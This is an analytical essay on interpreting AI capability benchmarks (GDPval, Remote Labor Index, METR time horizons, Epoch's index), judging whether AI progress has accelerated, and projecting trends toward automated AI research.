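| Typical results | documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, videos, floor plans, audio, web apps |
| Counts as a success | AI's version is at least as good as the professional's | AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
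| Later best score | about 74% | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The 47.6% belongs to Claude Opus 4.1, which Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described as approaching parity with professionals. GPT-5 was a close second. Parity is a little higher than it sounds, because the score includes ties. If a share $t$ of the comparisons are ties and the model wins as often as it loses, its score is

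$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 20% ties, parity is therefore 60%, not 50%. The later score of 74% is above parity unless nearly half the comparisons were ties.

OpenAI has since moved from GDPval to an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the new version. This gain can't be used to extend a line of older GDPval scores because it was measured on a different version of the test.

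On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from about 6 projects out of 240 to about 99 in 13 months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's figures for later models are 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

A chart-maker could have described the models of autumn 2025 as "nearly equal to professionals" using one measure, or as failing 97% of freelance projects using the other. The scoring rules don't explain the difference, since both count a tie as a success for AI.

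The main reason is probably that the work differs. Most GDPval tasks end in text, tables or slides, which language models can produce without viewing a screen. Many freelance projects require a model to operate design software and detect visual errors in the result. One client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

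Freelance projects also often need several files that fit together, so one bad file can spoil the whole delivery. As with Epoch's lists of requirements, a modest gain in quality can therefore produce a large gain in finished projects. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that gives credit for each requirement met, the score rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to read the Remote Labor Index result as a doubling of ability.

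The Center for AI Safety also changed how it ran the models. It gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with an average fee of $600 for the freelancers. Some of the rise since 2025 may therefore come from better tools rather than better models.

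The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the human judges gave it 6.3%. An AI judge may be good enough for a chart that only shows the order of models, but this one would have put GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high on a scale marked "percentage of freelance work".

One also can't convert the index into hours, because models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken the freelancers a long time as on short ones. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. These projects therefore don't support extending METR's "12 hours" to remote work in general.

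### Why test scores run ahead of work

Missing context accounts for part of the difference. An employee knows what the client said last month and which spreadsheet is out of date, while a typical test puts everything relevant in the instructions. The AA-Briefcase benchmark scatters the facts over thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

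Choosing tasks that a program can grade also favours AI, because developers can train a model on any such task by rewarding it whenever it passes. Models therefore get far more practice at work with a checkable answer than at work that depends on taste or judgement. Kwa thinks this bias is hard to avoid, because a benchmark designer would have to make gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on.

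In 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asked why models with a time horizon of about an hour hadn't automated jobs made up of ten-minute tasks. One answer was that kinds of task differ. Another was reliability, because the time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. Someone who does 30 short tasks a day with a 95% success rate on each will have a day without mistakes about once in five days. At 98%, slightly more than half of their days will be free of mistakes. Kwa estimates that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, especially if mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

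The remedy depends on which of these causes applies. Access to a company's files may solve a context problem without any change to the model. Unreliable work can still be useful if somebody can check it quickly. But if a model has only learned to satisfy automatic tests, neither file access nor quick checking will make its work good enough.

### Do real-work measures lag behind ability?

One can also argue that the benchmarks are more accurate and that measures of real work underestimate the models. People designed office software, code reviews and client briefs for other people, so a model may be able to do a job long before anyone has given it the right programs, permissions and instructions. The OSWorld failures fit this view, since a model that misses a button by a few pixels may still have chosen the right next step. METR also suggests that some human standards for documentation and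 formatting may matter less once AI systems maintain the code themselves, though it considers this somewhat unlikely.

This argument has considerable merit, and researchers could test it by running an old model with new tools. If Opus 4.6, which scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index, did much better with the current desktop and a critic, then the old score partly measured the tools. If it still scored about 4%, most of the later progress came from the models. Without such a test, people can use the argument to excuse any failure, just as they could use "hobbling" to excuse GPT-4's failures on Aschenbrenner's chart.

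The argument also doesn't justify the label "expert level" for readers who want to know what they can delegate today, because for them poor tools and a poor model have the same result. A chart can legitimately show what models could do under ideal conditions, but its title should make that clear.

### What to write on the chart

A good label names the task, the people and the standard of success, and claims no more than the judges actually decided. These examples use the results above:

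| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Exam that specialists also took | "Scores above PhD scientists on GPQA Diamond" |
| Automatically graded tasks with human times | "50% success on software tasks that take a newcomer 12 hours" |
| Review by maintainers | "Maintainers accept its code 31% as often as they would if it matched merged human code on every problem" |
| GDPval | "At least as good as a professional in 74% of blind comparisons of office documents" |
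| Remote Labor Index | "Matches or beats the paid freelancer on 41% of 240 projects" |
| Employer's list of requirements | "Meets 65% of Epoch's requirements, with no task acceptable as submitted" |
| Work an employer has handed over | "Usually makes Epoch's basic charts in one try" |

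## Judging whether progress has sped up

Anyone who writes "progress is accelerating" above a chart is making a claim about the slope of the line, not its height. The usual way to support it is to fit one straight line to the models before some date and another to the models after it, and then divide the later slope by the earlier one:

$$r = \frac{b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}}}$$

If the best models gained 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained 30 points a year since, $r$ is 2, and progress has doubled in speed.

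Moving the scale's zero doesn't change either slope, and changing its unit multiplies both by the same number, so neither change affects their ratio. For example, Epoch's choice to put its two anchor models at 130 and 150 doesn't affect whether its index shows a speed-up.

Uneven stretching does affect it. Suppose the upper part of the scale is stretched by half, so that a gain worth 20 points lower down appears as 30. The later pace of 30 points a year is then really 20, and the speed-up is $20/15$, or about 1.33. More generally, if $f$ is the function that turns an evenly spaced scale into the one on the chart,

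$$r_{\text{chart}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{f'(\text{later heights})}{f'(\text{earlier heights})}$$

where $f'$ is the amount by which the chart enlarges a small gain at a given height. A ratio of 2 can come from faster progress, from a scale that is twice as stretched at the top, or from some of each. Fitting the lines more precisely doesn't help to separate them.

Even on an agreed scale, people can describe the same change with different numbers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, compares the old doubling time of 7 months with a newer one of about 3.5 months. Time horizons used to grow about 3.3-fold a year and now grow about 10-fold. One could say that growth has tripled, or that it has doubled, because the slope on METR's logarithmic axis is twice as steep. The second description is better for a capability chart, for the same reasons that a logarithmic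 axis is.

### The bend of 2024

The two best-known charts, Epoch's index and METR's time horizons, get steeper in 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change in slope was real.

An extra parameter always lets a curve get closer to the data, as a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected, so finding that two lines fit better than one would not show that progress has sped up. Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later models, which a curve fitted to noise will usually do badly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a definite date, and measured their errors over the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the exercise.

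Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best on three of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

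Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the speed-up is better established than its size. It may also be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures that showed it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use those checks in training. By contrast, WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions in the same way.

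A sceptic can accept the statistics and still attribute the apparent speed-up to the benchmarks. Newer benchmarks may separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks separated their predecessors, and the index corrects for this poorly when few models score in the middle range of both. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.2, but so few older models score much above zero on it that the fitted slope is 0.1. Models that climb from 20% to 80% then gain about 14 index points by the true slope but 28 by the fitted one. An error of that kind is large enough to produce the whole bend in the trend.

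METR's chart may have a fault in the same place. Its collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and models were moving from the first set to the second at about the time the trend steepened. If each doubling of human time adds less difficulty among the longer tasks, the line will steepen there even if models are improving at a steady rate. Faults with a similar cause would then explain the bends in both charts, and their agreement would be poor evidence of a speed-up.

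Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes lets us check this explanation for time horizons. GPT-4 was at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the models spent most of that period crossing the flat stretch, and some of their apparent progress probably took little gain in ability. Progress should then have slowed, but in Lee's figures GPT-5 reached 3 hours eight months after o1, a doubling every 3.7 months, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months after that, a doubling every 3 months.

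The last of those steps is weak evidence because Opus 4.6 was so hard to measure. Its published range runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 8 months at the low end of that range to 1.3 months at the high end. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias because METR hasn't published the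 necessary data. If stronger people took on the harder tasks, their times make those tasks look too short, and the true trend is steeper than the charted one.

The doubt is harder to remove for ECI. WeirdML is the only one of Epoch's four measures that comes from a single test with no joins, and it is also the only one without a bend. That fits the sceptic's account, but a bend would have been hard to detect because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models. It seems likely that progress in programming and mathematics did speed up in 2024, since a known change in training came at the same time and the time horizons kept growing quickly past the join, though the factor of two is much less certain.

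### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio to one company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data on each stage of training and the computation it used, test results for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts. They also interviewed employees (about 15, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

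The scale was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. This doesn't affect a ratio of slopes taken within a single index.

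By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Their range is wider than the 95% interval because it allows for doubts about what the index measures as well as noise in the fit.

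Other choices of data and method give other figures:

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR's other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the gap between the first two rows to the absence of the newer models from the system card's data. The lower rows come from Lorica. All the figures are above 1, which is some evidence that progress has sped up, but "twice as fast" on its own suggests much more certainty than the table supports.

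#### A jump or a steeper line

A one-off jump can pass for a change of pace. Suppose the models keep gaining 15 points a year, but halfway through the year after October 2025 the company brings out a larger type of model that is 8 points better than the trend. If the models are evenly spaced, a line fitted to a period of $T$ years with a jump of height $h$ in the middle gains an extra

$$\frac{1.5\,h}{T}$$

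points a year. Here that is 12, so the fitted slope is 27 and the ratio is 1.8, although the pace before and after the jump was the same. With two years of data and the jump in the middle, the extra slope would be 6 and the ratio 1.4. The effect of a jump fades as data accumulate, and that of a real change of pace does not.

The obvious candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos, which came out in spring 2026 and belongs to a larger family than the Opus models. That is why Mowshowitz puts so much weight on the unreleased models that followed it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, though less than 1.9 times, and it rests on a handful of points.

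#### How much of it is due to AI

With faster growth in training computation ruled out, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 in the ratio implies that, without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was also told that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting researchers, and that AI working entirely on its own has contributed little so far.

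The slope can't settle any of this, because it would look the same whatever had caused it. The best rival explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thream that nostalgebraist began in 2024 and used in November 2026 to reply to METR. He points out that, when the data is broken down by company, the 2024 bend was in OpenAI's line. Anthropic's slope stayed the same until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, as the public index also shows. Each company's slope has therefore doubled once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. Perhaps Anthropic's doubling, like OpenAI's, was the effect of large-scale training on reasoning, a year later.

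This objection is serious, and the 1.4 in the table is consistent with it, since the baseline would already include the other companies' earlier acceleration. But it doesn't explain the interviews, and METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not. The two explanations also predict different trends. If Anthropic switched to a better training method, its line should be steeper but still straight. If AI is driving the research, each better model should help build the next one faster, and the line should keep bending upwards unless something else slows progress. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

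Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with access to all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

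METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Unusually slow progress in that period would directly inflate the ratio. dprkay reads the recent trend on the chart as 29 points a year, so the speed-up would be 1.45 if the normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15. METR says the estimate may also be too low because automation is still spreading through the research, because of the recent further rises, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

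### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Testing models on a fixed piece of text avoids one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, that people keep replacing them. In OpenAI's loss record, every base model since GPT-3.5 predicts the same held-out text, taken from the company's own code. The test has no pass mark or new questions, and there is no need to join results from different tests.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two connected lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a bend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

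A sharp steepening is surprising because, under the usual scaling law, steady growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten as it nears its floor. It means that effective compute grew much faster than before, that OpenAI found something the scaling law doesn't describe, or that the record is distorted.

Rescaling the chart doesn't remove the bend. One could argue that the distance from the floor matters more than the loss itself, because small gains become harder as a model approaches the floor. Mint's *Explained* lists the unknown floor among the drawbacks that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admits. With 0.91 as the typical loss in the earlier period and 0.82 in the later one, the rate of improvement relative to the distance from the floor rose about 8-fold if the floor is at 0 and about 9-fold if it is at 0.5. In both cases, the chart if anything understates the change.

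The slope of the slow period before the bend is more doubtful, because it averages the quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long stall that followed. The average fall was roughly 0.06 a year from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The recent fall is less than three times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that this is mostly OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and around March 2026 it finished a model, codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI had then solved the old problems and had plenty of unused computing power, so a few larger training runs in quick succession would produce the rest of the fall. OpenAI's explanation is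 similar. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote in the company's post attributes the steepening mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. If they are right, the seven-fold pace is real but shouldn't last once OpenAI has caught up.

The change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Mowshowitz mentions might also have exaggerated the stall, because the record gives the loss per token. If the new tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o, split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model no better than GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91, so the record could hide a real improvement of nearly 0.05. Counting that improvement in the earlier period would lower the ratio from 7 to between 4 and 5. Microsoft, which reported a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model,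 suggests measuring the loss per byte of text, which would remove the problem.

#### Loss and ability

The larger difficulty is that loss describes only the first stage of training. Anthropic answered OpenAI in December with its own loss curve and a comparison of loss with AECI, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These figures for OpenAI's models come from a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

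| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed, because the improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

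The loss record can't be used to check the 2024 bend, because the bend happened in a part of training that the record doesn't cover. A seven-fold change in the slope of the loss also doesn't imply a seven-fold change in the pace of anything else. The record on Epoch's public index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch's earlier trend of 14 points a year. That is about 1.4 times as fast, but the estimate is based on only two data points.

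The record does add a measure of pretraining on its own, and Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after that stage. A chart-maker could reasonably show the record in a separate panel with "pretraining" in the title.

### Dates, leaders and hidden models

A line can also bend because of which models are on it and when they appear. Suppose company A's best model is at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while company B's is at 90 and gains 20. After a year B takes the lead, and the slope of the frontier doubles from 10 to 20 although neither company has sped up. A frontier that follows the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards. The growth rate of a total can rise in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives combined revenue growth for leading AI companies of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and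 an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026. Much of that rise occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about 10-fold a year, was becoming a larger share of the total than OpenAI, which was growing 3- to 4-fold. Drawing a separate line for each company shows whether any company's growth rate has changed.

Release timing matters most when there are few models. A gain of 10 points in six months is a pace of 20 a year, but if the company holds the model back for another three months, the pace on the chart falls to about 13. Frequent releases can also distort the fit, because a period with many small updates gets more weight. To deal with this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases, then with a value for every day taken from straight lines between successive record-holders, and its conclusions about 2024 still held.

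Unreleased models fill in the most recent part of the chart but distort the trend if they are dated differently from released ones. Suppose companies normally release a model three months after finishing it, and progress runs at 15 points a year. An internal model plotted on the day its training ended will then sit almost 4 points above a line of public releases, because its date doesn't include the three-month wait. If all the internal models are at the right-hand end, the line will bend upwards there. A fair chart would use the end of training for every model or, where the company doesn't disclose that date, give the internal models their own symbol and fit the slope with and without them.

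The effect can be small. dprkay noticed that two of Anthropic's internal models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. The effect may grow, though. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curves Anthropic published in December end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's index.

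Then there is the start date. Someone who looks at the chart first and puts the break where the line seems to bend will find a speed-up more often than there is one. A late break also leaves little data after it. With $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years and a typical scatter of $s$ points around the line, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\frac{3.5\,s}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

If scores scatter around the trend by 3 points and the measured pace is 30 points a year, eight models over one year give a 95% range of about 23 to 37 points a year. Four models over six months give a range of about 9 to 51. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, progress appears to have doubled in speed, but with only those four models the true change could be anything from a slowdown to a more than threefold speed-up.

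## Projecting a trend to automated AI research

A rising trend line reaches any level if extended far enough, so a forecaster has to decide which level counts as automated AI research. AI companies and forecasters use similar names for quite different end points.

OpenAI has set two goals for automating AI research. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, the company reached this goal on time. The automated researcher would advance deep learning and alignment under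 human supervision and, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions. Neither definition includes a success rate, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has met either goal.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a longer ladder:

- **Automated coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
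- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
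- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could have an automated coder and still keep its engineers. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, and the two working together may do better than either alone.

The definitions of SIAR and ASI need a scale on which "twice the lead" has a definite meaning. Suppose the best researcher learns four times as much from an experiment as the median one. An AI whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median would learn 10 times as much as the median if leads are measured as differences, or 64 times as much if they are measured as ratios.

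### A threshold for the pace of progress

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles.

The baseline for the doubling is the pace without significant help from AI. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without that help and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

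Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate what doubling the pace of progress means. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years' growth, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to double the pace, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April to make this clear.

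On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on its general pace of improvement and its expectations for later models, not on the observed effects of its existing ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

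The policy allows this kind of decision because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner points out that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, so waiting for them could make a safety decision too late. However, outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. A chart-maker could mark the date of the announcement but not a height, because the threshold is a rate of progress and people still direct the research.

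### From a line to a date

For an end point that does have a height, the usual procedure is to choose a measure, decide what value of it stands for the end point, extend the trend to that value, and add time for whatever the measure leaves out. With time horizons, the forecast date is

$$T = T_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0} + G$$

- $H_0$ is the time horizon at the starting date $T_0$.
- $H^*$ is the time horizon that stands for the end point.
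- $d$ is the doubling time.
- $G$ is the extra time for what the measure leaves out.

METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, was 16 hours. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is about 10 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. Reaching it would take about 24 months at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 7 months, or about 12 months at one doubling every 105 days, which is close to the recent pace. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7 doublings from the 16-hour estimate.

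Those figures are for 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success was about ten times its horizon at 80%, so requiring 80% success adds another 3.3 doublings if the ratio stays the same.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 7 months each | At 105 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.4 | early 2028 | early 2027 |
| One month, 80% success | 6.7 | early 2030 | early 2028 |
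| One year, 50% success | 7.0 | spring 2030 | early 2028 |
| One year, 80% success | 10.3 | early 2032 | early 2029 |

The dates differ by five years before adding any gap. The choices of threshold and pace matter about equally, and the starting point matters less. If the true time horizon in March 2026 was 8 hours, every date moves back by one doubling time, which is 3.5 or 7 months.

In its original paper, METR projected that AI models would be able to do tasks that take humans a month in 2030. Projecting from Mythos Preview with the same doubling time gives 2028, because models improved faster than the long-run trend in the meantime.

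### What would justify the threshold

No measurement shows that a model with a time horizon of a month or a year could automate AI research, though both are convenient lengths to choose. It's also unclear what such a time horizon would mean. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that all the tasks in the collection are self-contained, while most month-long jobs involve other people. A three-year time horizon might mean that a model can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The data can't distinguish between the two because none of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a person.

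Forecasters therefore tend to set the threshold by judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had required an 80% time horizon of three years for an automated coder, but cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months. He may have been right to lower the threshold, but readers who see only the new date could attribute the whole shift to faster progress.

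Evidence from real work would be a better basis for the projection. Kwa suggests recording how people divide their time between prompting, waiting, checking and writing code when they use a model with a known time horizon. Researchers could repeat this with several generations of models to measure how much work each increase in time horizon saved. They would still have to extrapolate to full automation, but from these measurements instead of an impression.

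OpenAI's research intern goal provides a rough check of the method. If "a few days" means 24 to 40 working hours, a model at 16 hours needs another 0.6 to 1.3 doublings to get there. At one doubling every 105 days, that would happen between May and August 2026, and at one every 7 months, between July and December. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the goal, which fits reasonably well. But OpenAI was judging its own system, which still needed a good deal of human steering, so the match is weak evidence about a system that works alone.

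### Estimating the gap

The last term in the formula, $G$, covers the difference between the measured tasks and the work in the end point. Part of $G$ can be estimated from data. METR bases its task times on people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers on a handful of issues. Researchers at an AI company know their own code, so a model might need a time horizon of 5 to 18 months on METR's scale to match a month of one researcher's work. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which take 8 to 14 months at the fast pace and 16 to 29 months at the slow one.

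No comparable data exist for choosing a research question or deciding whether a surprising result is a bug. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) dealt with such gaps by estimating when models would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, then adding time for each difference between those tasks and real engineering. Three forecasts of a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. According to a note added later, the work relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

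Forecasters can also overestimate the total time by adding delays that overlap. Suppose models need 8 months to learn to work with unfamiliar tools and 12 months to become reliable enough. Adding the two gives 20 months, but if developers make progress on both at once, it may take only 12.

### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the fixed gap with a simulation of an AI company. It repeats these steps:

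1. The company's computation and human workforce grow along assumed paths.
2. Computation and better algorithms together determine effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
3. More automated coding lets the company carry out experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one.
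4. This research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute for the next round.

In its second step, the simulation extends METR's trend to the time horizon chosen for an automated coder, to work out how much effective compute that coder needs. Once the coder exists, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments, and progress towards a superhuman AI researcher depends mostly on research taste.

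After that, the outcome depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computation.

The group runs the simulation many times with different parameter values. It says that only some of these values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

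### When each doubling takes less time

One of the guesses has an enormous effect. The "doubling difficulty growth factor", $g$, determines whether each doubling of the time horizon requires more or less additional progress than the one before. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes $d$ months, $n$ doublings take

$$d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{\,n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}$$

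months. With $g = 1$ the time horizon grows exponentially and the total is just $dn$. A lower value makes growth faster than exponential, and a higher value makes it slower. This table assumes that the first doubling takes four months:

| $g$ | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 40 months | 80 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months | 229 months |

If $g = 0.9$, the total time never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings the end point requires, but if $g = 1.1$, twenty doublings take 19 years. According to METR, varying $g$ alone within plausible values can therefore put the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

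Existing data can't determine the value of $g$. Three doublings take 12 months if $g$ is 1 and 10.8 months if it is 0.9, a difference of about five weeks. But a factor-of-two error in one model's time horizon moves that model along the trend by one doubling, or four months.

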